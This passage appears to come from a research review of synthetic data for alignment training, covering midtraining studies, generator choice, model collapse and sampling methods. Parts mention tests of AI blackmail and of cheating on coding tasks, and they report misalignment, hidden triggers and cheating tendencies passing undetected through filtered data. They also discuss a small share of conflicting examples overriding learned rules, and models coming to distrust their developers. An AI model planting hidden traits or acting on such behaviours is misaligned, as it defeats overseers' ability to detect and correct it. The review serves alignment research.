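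However, the test is fairly close to the training data. The documents describe an AI system choosing between a good and a bad action, and every test question asks the model to make the same kind of choice. This similarity matters for the later attempt to reproduce the result.

### Two studies that changed the generator

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used synthetic documents to make a model more considerate of animals. For one experiment, they gave the same template to three tuned models and collected 1,000 documents from each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set, then tested it on 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of urban foxes. A language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it offered ways to reduce harm.

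The student scored 46.7% with documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's training for broad instruction following makes it better at conveying values than models trained mainly for speed or reasoning, but they didn't test this.

A simpler possible explanation is that the judge favoured its own student. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote that student's training data and marked its answers, and Li and colleagues found that judges favour such students, especially on subjective questions. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they don't rule out this bias. They also don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs, because each generator had only one. Marking the same answers again with an unrelated judge would test for the bias with little extra work.

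Brazilek and Tidmarsh also made their documents repetitive on purpose, varying the subject but keeping phrases such as "welfare considerations" throughout, hoping to build a strong association. In another experiment, the average similarity between documents was 0.476, compared with 0.207 for a set of questions and answers on the same theme. The student trained on the documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. This shows that a fairly uniform dataset can have a large effect on a narrow value, but not that repetition helps, because the first student had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

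In the other comparison, *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on neutral questions about threatening scenes, such as what equipment a dark laboratory contains. They expected this to make the models more cautious without any examples of refusal. To create the data, a tuned teacher model turns summaries of AI safety papers into prompts for an image generator, then answers questions about the images.

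The pipeline was run with four teachers, using 60 images and about 360 question–answer pairs for each. The student, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was tested on FigStep, a set of attacks that hide a harmful request as text inside an image.

| Teacher | Average answer length, characters | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 659 | 12.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,322 | 22.2% |
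| GPT-5 | 769 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,467 | 28.8% |

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest teacher, produced the safest student. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its image prompts, which were short and concrete, with details like red warning signs and surveillance cameras that the image generator followed closely. GPT-5's prompts were more abstract, Claude's mixed threatening details with reassuring ones, and Gemini's included too many details. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading the prompts. The teachers also wrote the answers, so separating the effect of the prompts from that of the answers would require a test that kept the answers fixed.

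In another experiment, they trained twelve more students on 50 images each, with each student's images all in one style, such as photorealistic or vintage. The attack success rate was between 11.2% and 13.7% for all twelve, with a standard deviation of only 0.74 points, so gaps of ten points between teachers are unlikely to be noise from training. The single-style sets also did about as well as GPT-4o-mini's ordinary set, so variety of style made no measurable difference.

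The study still tested only one student model on one benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o is related to the teacher that performed best, which could bias its judgments, but there is less room for bias in deciding whether a reply complies with a harmful request than in grading moral reasoning.

These two studies are reason enough to try several generators on a small scale, since a team can't reliably pick the best one by its general ability. For a simple goal, such as more caution or more concern for animals, a consistent message may matter more than breadth. But in advice on ethical dilemmas, the right answer changes with the details, so a consistent message could easily become a fixed verdict.

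### Does the training carry over to realistic tests?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is the most direct challenge to Tice and colleagues' result, and it uses their own documents. The experiment compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

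On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On a wider set of chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations, the copy trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, the average scores did not differ significantly.

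Two of the chat tests were exceptions. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of what the AI in the story chose to do.

If so, a broader generator would not help much. Stories in which the AI behaves badly worked about as well as stories in which it behaves well, so better-written or more varied versions would probably change little. A different kind of document might help more. The options the researchers list include documents about a model's specification and examples of reasoning about how to comply with it, which are close to what Anthropic used.

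The negative result is compatible with Anthropic's findings. Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. OpenAI's aligned documents helped most clearly on blackmail, the main measure for Anthropic's documents. OpenAI's researchers add that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

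Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw something similar on a smaller scale. Their student trained on documents outscored the one trained on questions and answers, but after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the two scored almost the same, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

### Can a few conflicting examples undo it?

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) tested how easily later training can override what a model learned from documents. Its documents are set in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. One set describes clerks who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs that year. The other describes clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

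After midtraining on one set and some general instruction tuning, a model learned the task from 8,192 examples. In all of them, following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which rule to follow. The model was then tested on cases where the two rules disagree. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time when it had read 190 million tokens about it.

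When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) were replaced with cases in which the charter pointed to one crew but the answer was the cheapest one, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, replacing 2% of the data with charter-following examples cut a profit-seeking model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The charter model discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often with the replaced examples as without them, so an ordinary chat test would have missed the change.

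This is a severe result, but it is not surprising that the model learned from just 164 examples. They were the only fine-tuning examples that showed what to do when the rules conflict, and they all gave the same answer. Real post-training data can easily contain a small share of examples that reward the wrong thing, so the setup is still a reasonable warning.

A broader generator is unlikely to make models more resistant to conflicting fine-tuning examples, because the midtraining documents were already varied. Four tuned models from three developers wrote the main set, following a grid of 36 subject areas and 68 document types. Each model revised its own drafts, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. More midtraining made models only slightly more resistant. Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data looks like a better use of effort.

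Coverage mattered more in another of their experiments. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a case. The documents covered all seven, but this time the fine-tuning examples, which all followed the charter, demonstrated only five. GLM followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

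If a team wants its model to handle a kind of dilemma, the data should probably include concrete cases of it. That supports the general argument for wide coverage. But the reliable way to get that coverage is to list the cases and check each one, as the researchers did with the clauses, because a base model left to continue a document could easily skip the rare ones.

Most of these experiments used a single training run, and the task is far simpler than giving ethical advice. The fine-tuning answers were assignments without reasons, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that including reasons made alignment data much more effective. It would be useful to know whether examples that explain why the charter matters would hold up better against the 2%.

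### Could models recognise the documents as fabricated?

In June 2026, Alexandre Variengien argued in a forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, that synthetic documents could make future models distrust their developers. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events in these documents. A capable model might therefore work out that its developers had invented the events. To make sense of their attempt to shape its view of the world, it could draw on a role from fiction, the child who rebels after discovering that its parents have lied.

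Variengien expects this only in models that understand their own situation well, so tests on today's models might show nothing wrong. That makes the objection hard to test, and Variengien calls it speculative.

One objection in the replies to the post cites Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that the reliability of a document's stated source made little difference to how well this training worked. Another is that a model has little awareness of its situation while it reads the documents in pretraining. By the time it does, it will have read many kinds of synthetic text and would have no obvious reason to resent these documents in particular. Variengien answers that Slocum and colleagues used only about 20 million tokens, compared with the 11 billion that Tice and colleagues generated, and that even Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs contradicting basic world knowledge were fragile.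 Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that obviously synthetic text, including their own, still influences models, but their student model had only 8 billion parameters, and the worry is about much more capable models.

A base model could help with part of this problem. Its text looks less like a chatbot's, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues found with film reviews, so a later model would have fewer stylistic clues that the text is synthetic. But the objection is mainly to false content. A more realistic account of an event that never happened is still false, and a model that discovered the falsehood might have more reason for distrust.

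The documents' claims therefore matter more than the choice of model to write them. Anthropic's first stories are clearly fiction, and the instructions for its other documents forbid dates, named experts, and invented facts about the outside world. A tuned model can follow these rules and a second copy can check the result, while a base model would probably add names and studies because real articles contain them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's template, by contrast, asks for "realistic statistics" and has a randomly chosen institution confirm that AI systems trained to be helpful and harmless develop empathy for animals. Documents like these are the most open to Variengien's objection.

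Variengien and the critics agree on one easy precaution, telling the model during training that the stories are synthetic and why they are there. One commenter also proposed giving more weight to real documents that might make a model more cooperative. That would avoid having to choose a generator, but there may not be enough such documents.

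## How do a generator's distortions reach later models?

A student model picks up its generator's distortions mainly by imitation. Training moves it towards the frequencies in the generator's text, even where those are wrong. Repeating the process can amplify the distortion, but in experiments that start each new model from the same base, inherited traits mostly persist or fade.

### One round of imitation

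Suppose answer A is right for 70% of the people who ask a certain question and B for the other 30%, but the generator writes A 95% of the time. SFT minimises the cross-entropy between the generator's distribution $q$ and the student's distribution $p$, which Lambert splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p)=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first part is the generator's own entropy, which the student can't change. The second part reaches zero when $p$ equals $q$, and the formula doesn't include the correct figure of 70%, so a student that fits the data perfectly will also write A 95% of the time.

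The training loss doesn't show this distortion. The lowest possible loss is lower on the generator's answers (0.20) than on answers with the right 70/30 split (0.61), because narrower data is easier to predict. A team comparing the two runs might well think the distorted data was better. But the student trained on the generator's text would have a loss of 0.93 on answers with the right split.

Some ways of collecting answers add to the distortion. Lambert describes an older method of distillation (training a student on a teacher's outputs) that keeps only one high-probability answer to each prompt, which here would be A every time. Newer on-policy methods train the student on its own text, but still train it to match the teacher's distribution.

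Adding other data or filtering does change the target. If half the examples come from people who answer A 70% of the time, the student learns the average of their 70% and the generator's 95%, which is 82.5%. If a filter keeps answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the student's target becomes proportional to $q(y)\,a(y)$. To get back to 70/30, the filter would have to keep every B and only about 12% of the As, which leaves a sixth of the data. Its designer would also have to know that 70% was right. No filter can recover a kind of answer that the generator never writes.

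Real student models don't fit their training data perfectly. They start with their own tendencies, and a short training run leaves many of those in place. The argument also applies only to prompts like the ones in the data. It predicts the direction in which training shifts the student's behavior better than it predicts the student's final behavior.

### Elias in the lighthouse

The best-documented case of a strange pattern in model-written text is in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026). Hamilton and Mimno gave four models (the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) five versions of the request "write a story", 1,000 times each. A language model then extracted the characters' names, professions and settings from the 20,000 stories.

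At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions, such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source by counting the words at each stage of Olmo 3's training data and in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives occurrences per million words.

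| Word | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in its post-training data | Olmo 3's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

People almost never call a character Elara, so other language models probably wrote most of the post-training stories that use the name. Olmo 3 seems to have inherited the name from those stories, but it used "Elara" about 60 times as often as its post-training stories did, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often, which simple copying can't explain. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words.

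Most of those 3,053 stories were in the SFT data because most of the stories overall were there. The share of stories with one of the words was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. The higher shares in the later stages fit the earlier calculation, in which preference tuning raised an option from 1% to over 99%. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have trained the model to favour lighthouses. Counting the words in the rejected answers would be an easy check.

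They speculate that alignment makes models avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and that the lighthouse stories are among the safe ones left over. Another possibility is that the counts combine very different requests. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, where the user has already chosen the characters. If Elara was common in answers to completely open requests, a student could use her name very often in its own open-ended stories without exaggerating the pattern in its training data.

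The four models also differ more than you would expect from the headline figure. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's, while Claude rarely used any of the three names but wrote about lighthouses more than the others did. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 models in four languages and likewise found that the favourite names depend on the model and the language. The names are therefore less likely than the lighthouse to come from a single shared source.

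Even a small source of distortion could matter to a team generating ten thousand dilemmas. If 4% of them feature the same timid junior employee, a reviewer reading a sample might not notice, and a model trained on the dilemmas could still come to favour that character.

### Inherited length, tone and taste

A student doesn't always become more like its generator. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, then trained each model on both sets of answers. On a separate set of test prompts, Llama averaged 197 tokens per answer before training and Mixtral averaged 148. Llama's average rose to 330 after training on Mixtral's answers, even though Mixtral had been the less wordy model. Mixtral's rose to 346 after training on Llama's. When each model trained on its own answers, its average length hardly changed.

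Toxicity followed a similar pattern. Shimabucoro and colleagues scored 25 continuations of each provocative prompt for toxicity, from 0 to 100, and averaged the highest score for each prompt. Mixtral's average rose from 65 to 87 after training on answers from Llama 2 7B, which averaged 72. Those answers responded to ordinary requests, so they probably weren't toxic. More likely, fine-tuning on ordinary tasks undid some of Mixtral's safety training, an explanation that Shimabucoro and colleagues take from earlier work.

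These results mean that a team can't predict a student's habits just by measuring the generator's. They are still consistent with the cross-entropy argument, because the models made only one pass through the data and the tests used other prompts.

Students' preferences between answers changed more predictably. Training a student on another model's answers made it agree with that model's judgments more often, by up to 13 percentage points. After training on Mixtral's answers, Llama 2 7B also agreed with human judges 56% of the time, up from 52%, but it chose the longer answer more often too. The model a student started from still influenced its preferences more than the training data did.

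Selecting the data can reverse an unwanted change. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained Mixtral on the least toxic of several Llama 2 7B answers to each prompt, its toxicity score fell to 43, whereas it rose to 70 with randomly chosen answers. Selection would be much harder for a trait that no program can score, such as a tendency to side with employers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

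Filters fail when the trait isn't visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numerical, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially. As a control, they also trained on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction.

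Misalignment spread in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also spread through written mathematical reasoning that they had filtered for correct answers and aligned content. Language models couldn't reliably find the hidden traits in the data when asked.

The effect generally required the generator and the student to share a base model. GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to copies of itself but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think both started from the same checkpoint.

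A theorem in the paper explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student starts with weights $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training has moved the teacher from there to $\theta_T$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some input change with each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its weights change by approximately

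$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,(\theta_T-\theta_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to $\lVert J(\theta_T-\theta_0)\rVert^2$, which is never negative. So the step can't lead away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the two models have different starting weights, the student's $J$ is no longer the one that shaped the teacher's outputs, and the guarantee disappears.

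Later studies confirm the effect but differ on how robust it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's "rank" limits how complex a change it can make. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

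How strongly the trait spread also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to spread.

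Experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggest that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait didn't transfer. LoRA, a low-rank add-on, is well suited to learning a single vector, which may be why it matters for the transfer.

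Developers who train all of a model's weights may therefore face less risk. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains its models. More serious traits can also transfer. In October 2026, *Beyond Owls* reported that a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in an agent task had transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup.

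Alignment data is ordinary prose, which may transmit a generator's traits better than numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference also transferred when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Using a different model family for the student may not fully prevent this, since Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that natural language could transmit a trait between architectures.

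Narrowness might spread in this way too. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models* reports that a model's tendency to favour certain nouns passed partly to students trained on its number sequences. In very small models, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found stronger transfer from teachers whose first numbers were less varied, with a rank correlation of −0.77 across eleven models. Neither result is strong evidence about a modern assistant, but they suggest that a narrow generator could be worse both because it writes repetitive text and because it passes on its other traits more strongly.

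When a developer generates its own training data, the generator and the student usually share a base model, as when Anthropic used Sonnet 4 to write the dilemmas and answers for training Sonnet 4. In that case, the student already has most of what the generator passes on. The risk is greater when the generator is a different tuning of the same base. An untuned base model has fewer acquired traits to pass on, which modestly favours using one, though none of these studies compared base generators with tuned ones.

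### Sharpening over several generations

If each generation narrows its output a little and then trains the next one, the effects multiply. Preference tuning can raise the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1, as the calculation with typicality bias showed. Take a power of 1.5 and suppose that each student copies its generator exactly before its own preference tuning. After $k$ generations, the original probabilities have been raised to the power $1.5^k$:

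| Generation | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The three answers remain equally good, but C falls from 20% of the answers to about 4%, though no single step looks alarming.

Fresh data limits the distortion. Suppose half of each generation's examples come from the original distribution and half from the previous model, and the student then undergoes the same sharpening. A's share is 0.68 after three generations and levels off just under 0.75. That is still too high, but C never disappears. This example is only illustrative, since real preference tuning doesn't apply the same power to every prompt and a real student doesn't copy its generator exactly.

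### Model collapse

Repeated training can narrow a model even if nobody favors some answers over others. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" for this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In the simplest example, someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats the process.

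The usual maximum-likelihood fit slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average. With 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 50 rounds it is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$$

of the original. A typical run does worse, ending at around 36%, because a few runs with unusually wide curves hold up the average. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, use a fit that corrects the underestimate. The expected variance then stays the same, but random errors still accumulate, and the variance of any single run eventually falls to zero.

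Sample size matters a great deal. With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected variance would fall by only 0.5% in 50 rounds. Rare cases are easier to lose. If one dilemma in ten thousand concerns medical consent for a prisoner, a random set of ten thousand has a 37% chance of containing none. A student trained only on a set without one has no example to learn from, and its own output may then omit the case permanently.

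Experiments with language models show similar losses. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models for four generations, each on the previous generation's answers. The answers became less accurate about diseases and chemicals, and the supplied text supported fewer of the answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct became worse at predicting human-written text with each of five rounds of training on its own output. Its synthetic text contained too few surprising passages, even at a temperature of 1.

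All these examples replace the old data with new synthetic data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that adding the synthetic data to the real data instead keeps the error bounded. Qiao and colleagues give the matching result for the bell curve. If each round adds $n$ synthetic numbers to everything collected so far, the expected variance settles at a fraction

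$$\alpha_n=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of the original. For $n=100$ this is about 98%, however many rounds there are.

Accumulating data limits the loss of variance because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing pool. When each batch replaces the last, every round removes about $1/n$ of the variance. When batches accumulate, round $t$ removes only about $1/(nt^2)$, and those losses add up to a finite total. The real numbers become a tiny share of the pool, but they and the early batches still limit how far the pool drifts.

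Lambert associates model collapse with training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. He writes that human data, several teacher models, deduplication and strong quality filters largely prevent it. The first three fit the theory well, but quality filters can cause a separate problem.

### Selection is a separate cause

Choosing the best outputs narrows a model even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate raters. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and 55% of raters prefer A. For each prompt, the model writes two answers, a rater picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If $p$ is A's share, its share in the next generation is

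$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\times 0.55=p+0.1\,p(1-p)$$

The first round raises A's share from 50% to 52.5%. It reaches about 73% after ten rounds and exceeds 99% after fifty. No sampling error is involved, so larger datasets don't help. The raters' 55/45 split reasonably reflected a close call, but repeated selection has turned it into a near-unanimous preference for A.

Ferbach and colleagues (2024) found that preference-based selection makes variance vanish in this kind of loop. Qiao and colleagues prove that this can happen even when data accumulate and the original data stay in the pool. In their model, each round keeps only the synthetic samples closest to some ideal point. The average moves to that point, and the variance falls to zero following a power law, quickly at first and then slowly.

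The proof assumes bell curves and a fixed ideal. It is most relevant where the filter's standard of quality covers only part of what the data should contain. Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators, using filters that each compared images with a small, skewed set of real pictures. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a measure of coverage was 0.48 with random selection and between 0.35 and 0.47 with three existing filters. Combining the reference sets of ten parties raised it to 0.57 or 0.58. But on two other collections, the existing filters did at least as well as random selection, so a skewed reference isn't always harmful.

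A judge that scores ethical advice could easily have skewed examples of good answers. If they all counsel caution, the judge will discard sound answers that recommend acting, and each round will leave fewer of them. Having more people choose doesn't remove the problem. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2025) studies a loop in which a developer filters a model's outputs and the public then decides which ones spread. It proves that, under the standard preference model, no such process can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and be independent of where it started. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) adds that when several models train on one another's output, stronger selection doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to its users' preferences.

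### When each new model starts afresh

Developers usually pretrain a new model from scratch instead of tuning last year's assistant again. The old assistant can influence the new one only through text, so experiments that restart each generation from a base model match this practice most closely.

The most relevant of these papers, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), gave models various character traits and repeatedly trained them on their own answers, many of them to dilemmas or requests for advice. Under SFT, the traits mostly persisted or faded, and the rare increases depended on narrow training settings. Repeated DPO on the same model amplified traits while the writing stayed coherent, but restarting from the base model each cycle removed the amplification.

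Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a subliminal trait for ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences from this first teacher. They repeated the process with each new model as the teacher, in three separate chains. On questions about choosing an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls every time, the next generation 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because most of their first teachers' output passed the numbers-only filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

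A trait can remain in a model after it disappears from the model's behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model's activations made that model mention owls. A behavioural test without the default prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

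Both studies are fairly reassuring that distortions won't grow out of control, but their starting model never changes. In practice, each new base model is trained on some of its predecessors' text. Pretraining probably resembles accumulation, since the older human writing stays in the corpus. Post-training is closer to replacement, because developers tend to use their latest tuned models to write the answers, as with the two models that generated most of Olmo 3 Think's SFT data. Alignment data is therefore more exposed to inherited distortions than the model's general knowledge is.

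Restarting also doesn't remove the influence of the developer's preferences. If the same written standard and closely related judges select the answers for every generation of models, each new model is trained on data that has already been through all the earlier rounds of selection.

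## Can a tuned generator be made broader and better calibrated?

A team can make a tuned generator much broader, often just by asking for several items at once. Getting the frequencies right is harder and usually takes further training on examples that already have the right frequencies. Most tests measure only the generator's output, and there is direct evidence that the added variety helps a student model only when it comes from changes to the prompt.

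### Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature is easy, but it can't do much for a model that is nearly certain of one answer, as GPT-4o was in the 70/30 test. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiments, a temperature of 1.5 lowered the distance from the real results by only 0.015, while varying the prompts lowered it by 0.112. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing the temperature made little difference to how well student models learned from a tuned model's data.

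Min-p sampling makes high temperatures safer by discarding tokens that are too unlikely compared with the most likely one. This removes some nonsense, but it can't bring back a good answer that the model hardly ever gives.

### Changing the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested whether prompting could make GPT-4o as varied as an untuned Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the average similarity between items, so lower numbers mean more variety.

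| Method | Emails | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one item per call | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, different examples in each prompt | 0.511 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, several items per reply | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Llama base model, one item per call | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Plain sampling from the base model beat every prompting method except personas on mathematics problems, where the variety was mostly flavour text. Asking for several items per reply came close, especially for emails. The comparison mixes two developers' models, because the tuned Llama often strayed from the task with these prompts.

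Zhu and colleagues trained students on data from the prompting methods, with mixed results. On all four tasks, students did better when trained on drafts that a small base model wrote and GPT-4o corrected.

Telling a tuned model about its bias hardly helps. Jang and colleagues tried seven additions to the prompt, including feedback, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.52 for the plain prompt.

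Rewording the request works better. On five open-ended survey tasks with four small tuned models, paraphrasing the question between calls raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, roughly the effect of having 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changing only surface features such as spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01. In the main survey experiment, which also varied the option order, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas tracked the real gap more closely (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the added variety wasn't just noise.

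Lists of topics, like Anthropic's tree of document types, give a team the most direct control over how often each topic appears. If 5% of the entries are about medical consent, about 5% of the dilemmas will be too, however often the generator would otherwise produce them. The list doesn't control variation within an entry, so dilemmas from the same entry may still be much alike. Mixing languages may also help. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing them broadens the range of cultural knowledge and values in a model's outputs.

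### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' prompting method, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers together with their probabilities. For the ten thousand dilemmas, the prompt might be:

> Generate five ethical dilemmas that a user might bring to an adviser, with the probability of each.

Suppose the model gives its five dilemmas probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. To draw one dilemma, a team divides each probability by their sum, 0.80, so it picks the first dilemma 37.5% of the time and the last about 6% of the time. A team that mainly wants variety can keep all five and repeat the request. Zhang and colleagues did this in their writing and data experiments, so they asked for probabilities in the prompt but did not use them to choose among the responses.

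The idea is that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to any request. For one joke, that is a particular joke, but for five, it is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for probabilities brings the list closer to the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

The table shows diversity scores averaged over the models tested. A score of 100 would mean that the outputs have nothing in common.

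| Task | One per call | List of five | Five with probabilities | Reasoning, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

By this measure, asking only for a list gives 60% to 90% of the gain from the basic version of verbalized sampling. The probabilities made a larger difference in human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the diversity of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 with probabilities.

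Other evidence suggests the probabilities add nothing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers using the simpler prompt and 77.6% using the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The questions were simple, so the result may not carry over to stories or dilemmas.

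Asking for several answers at once lowers their quality. Zhang and colleagues' judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave lower marks to both plain lists and the basic version of verbalized sampling. The drop was smaller for larger models and disappeared when they reasoned first. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. To get more unusual items, a team can ask for answers with probabilities below, say, 0.01. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovers only about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

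Verbalized sampling can bring the frequencies of a model's answers closer to real ones. In one experiment, models played people being asked to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the amounts they gave were closer to what real participants gave than with ordinary prompting, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

Zhang and colleagues also trained student models on the output. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, and Qwen3 32B answered all of them. The table shows accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three small Qwen student models.

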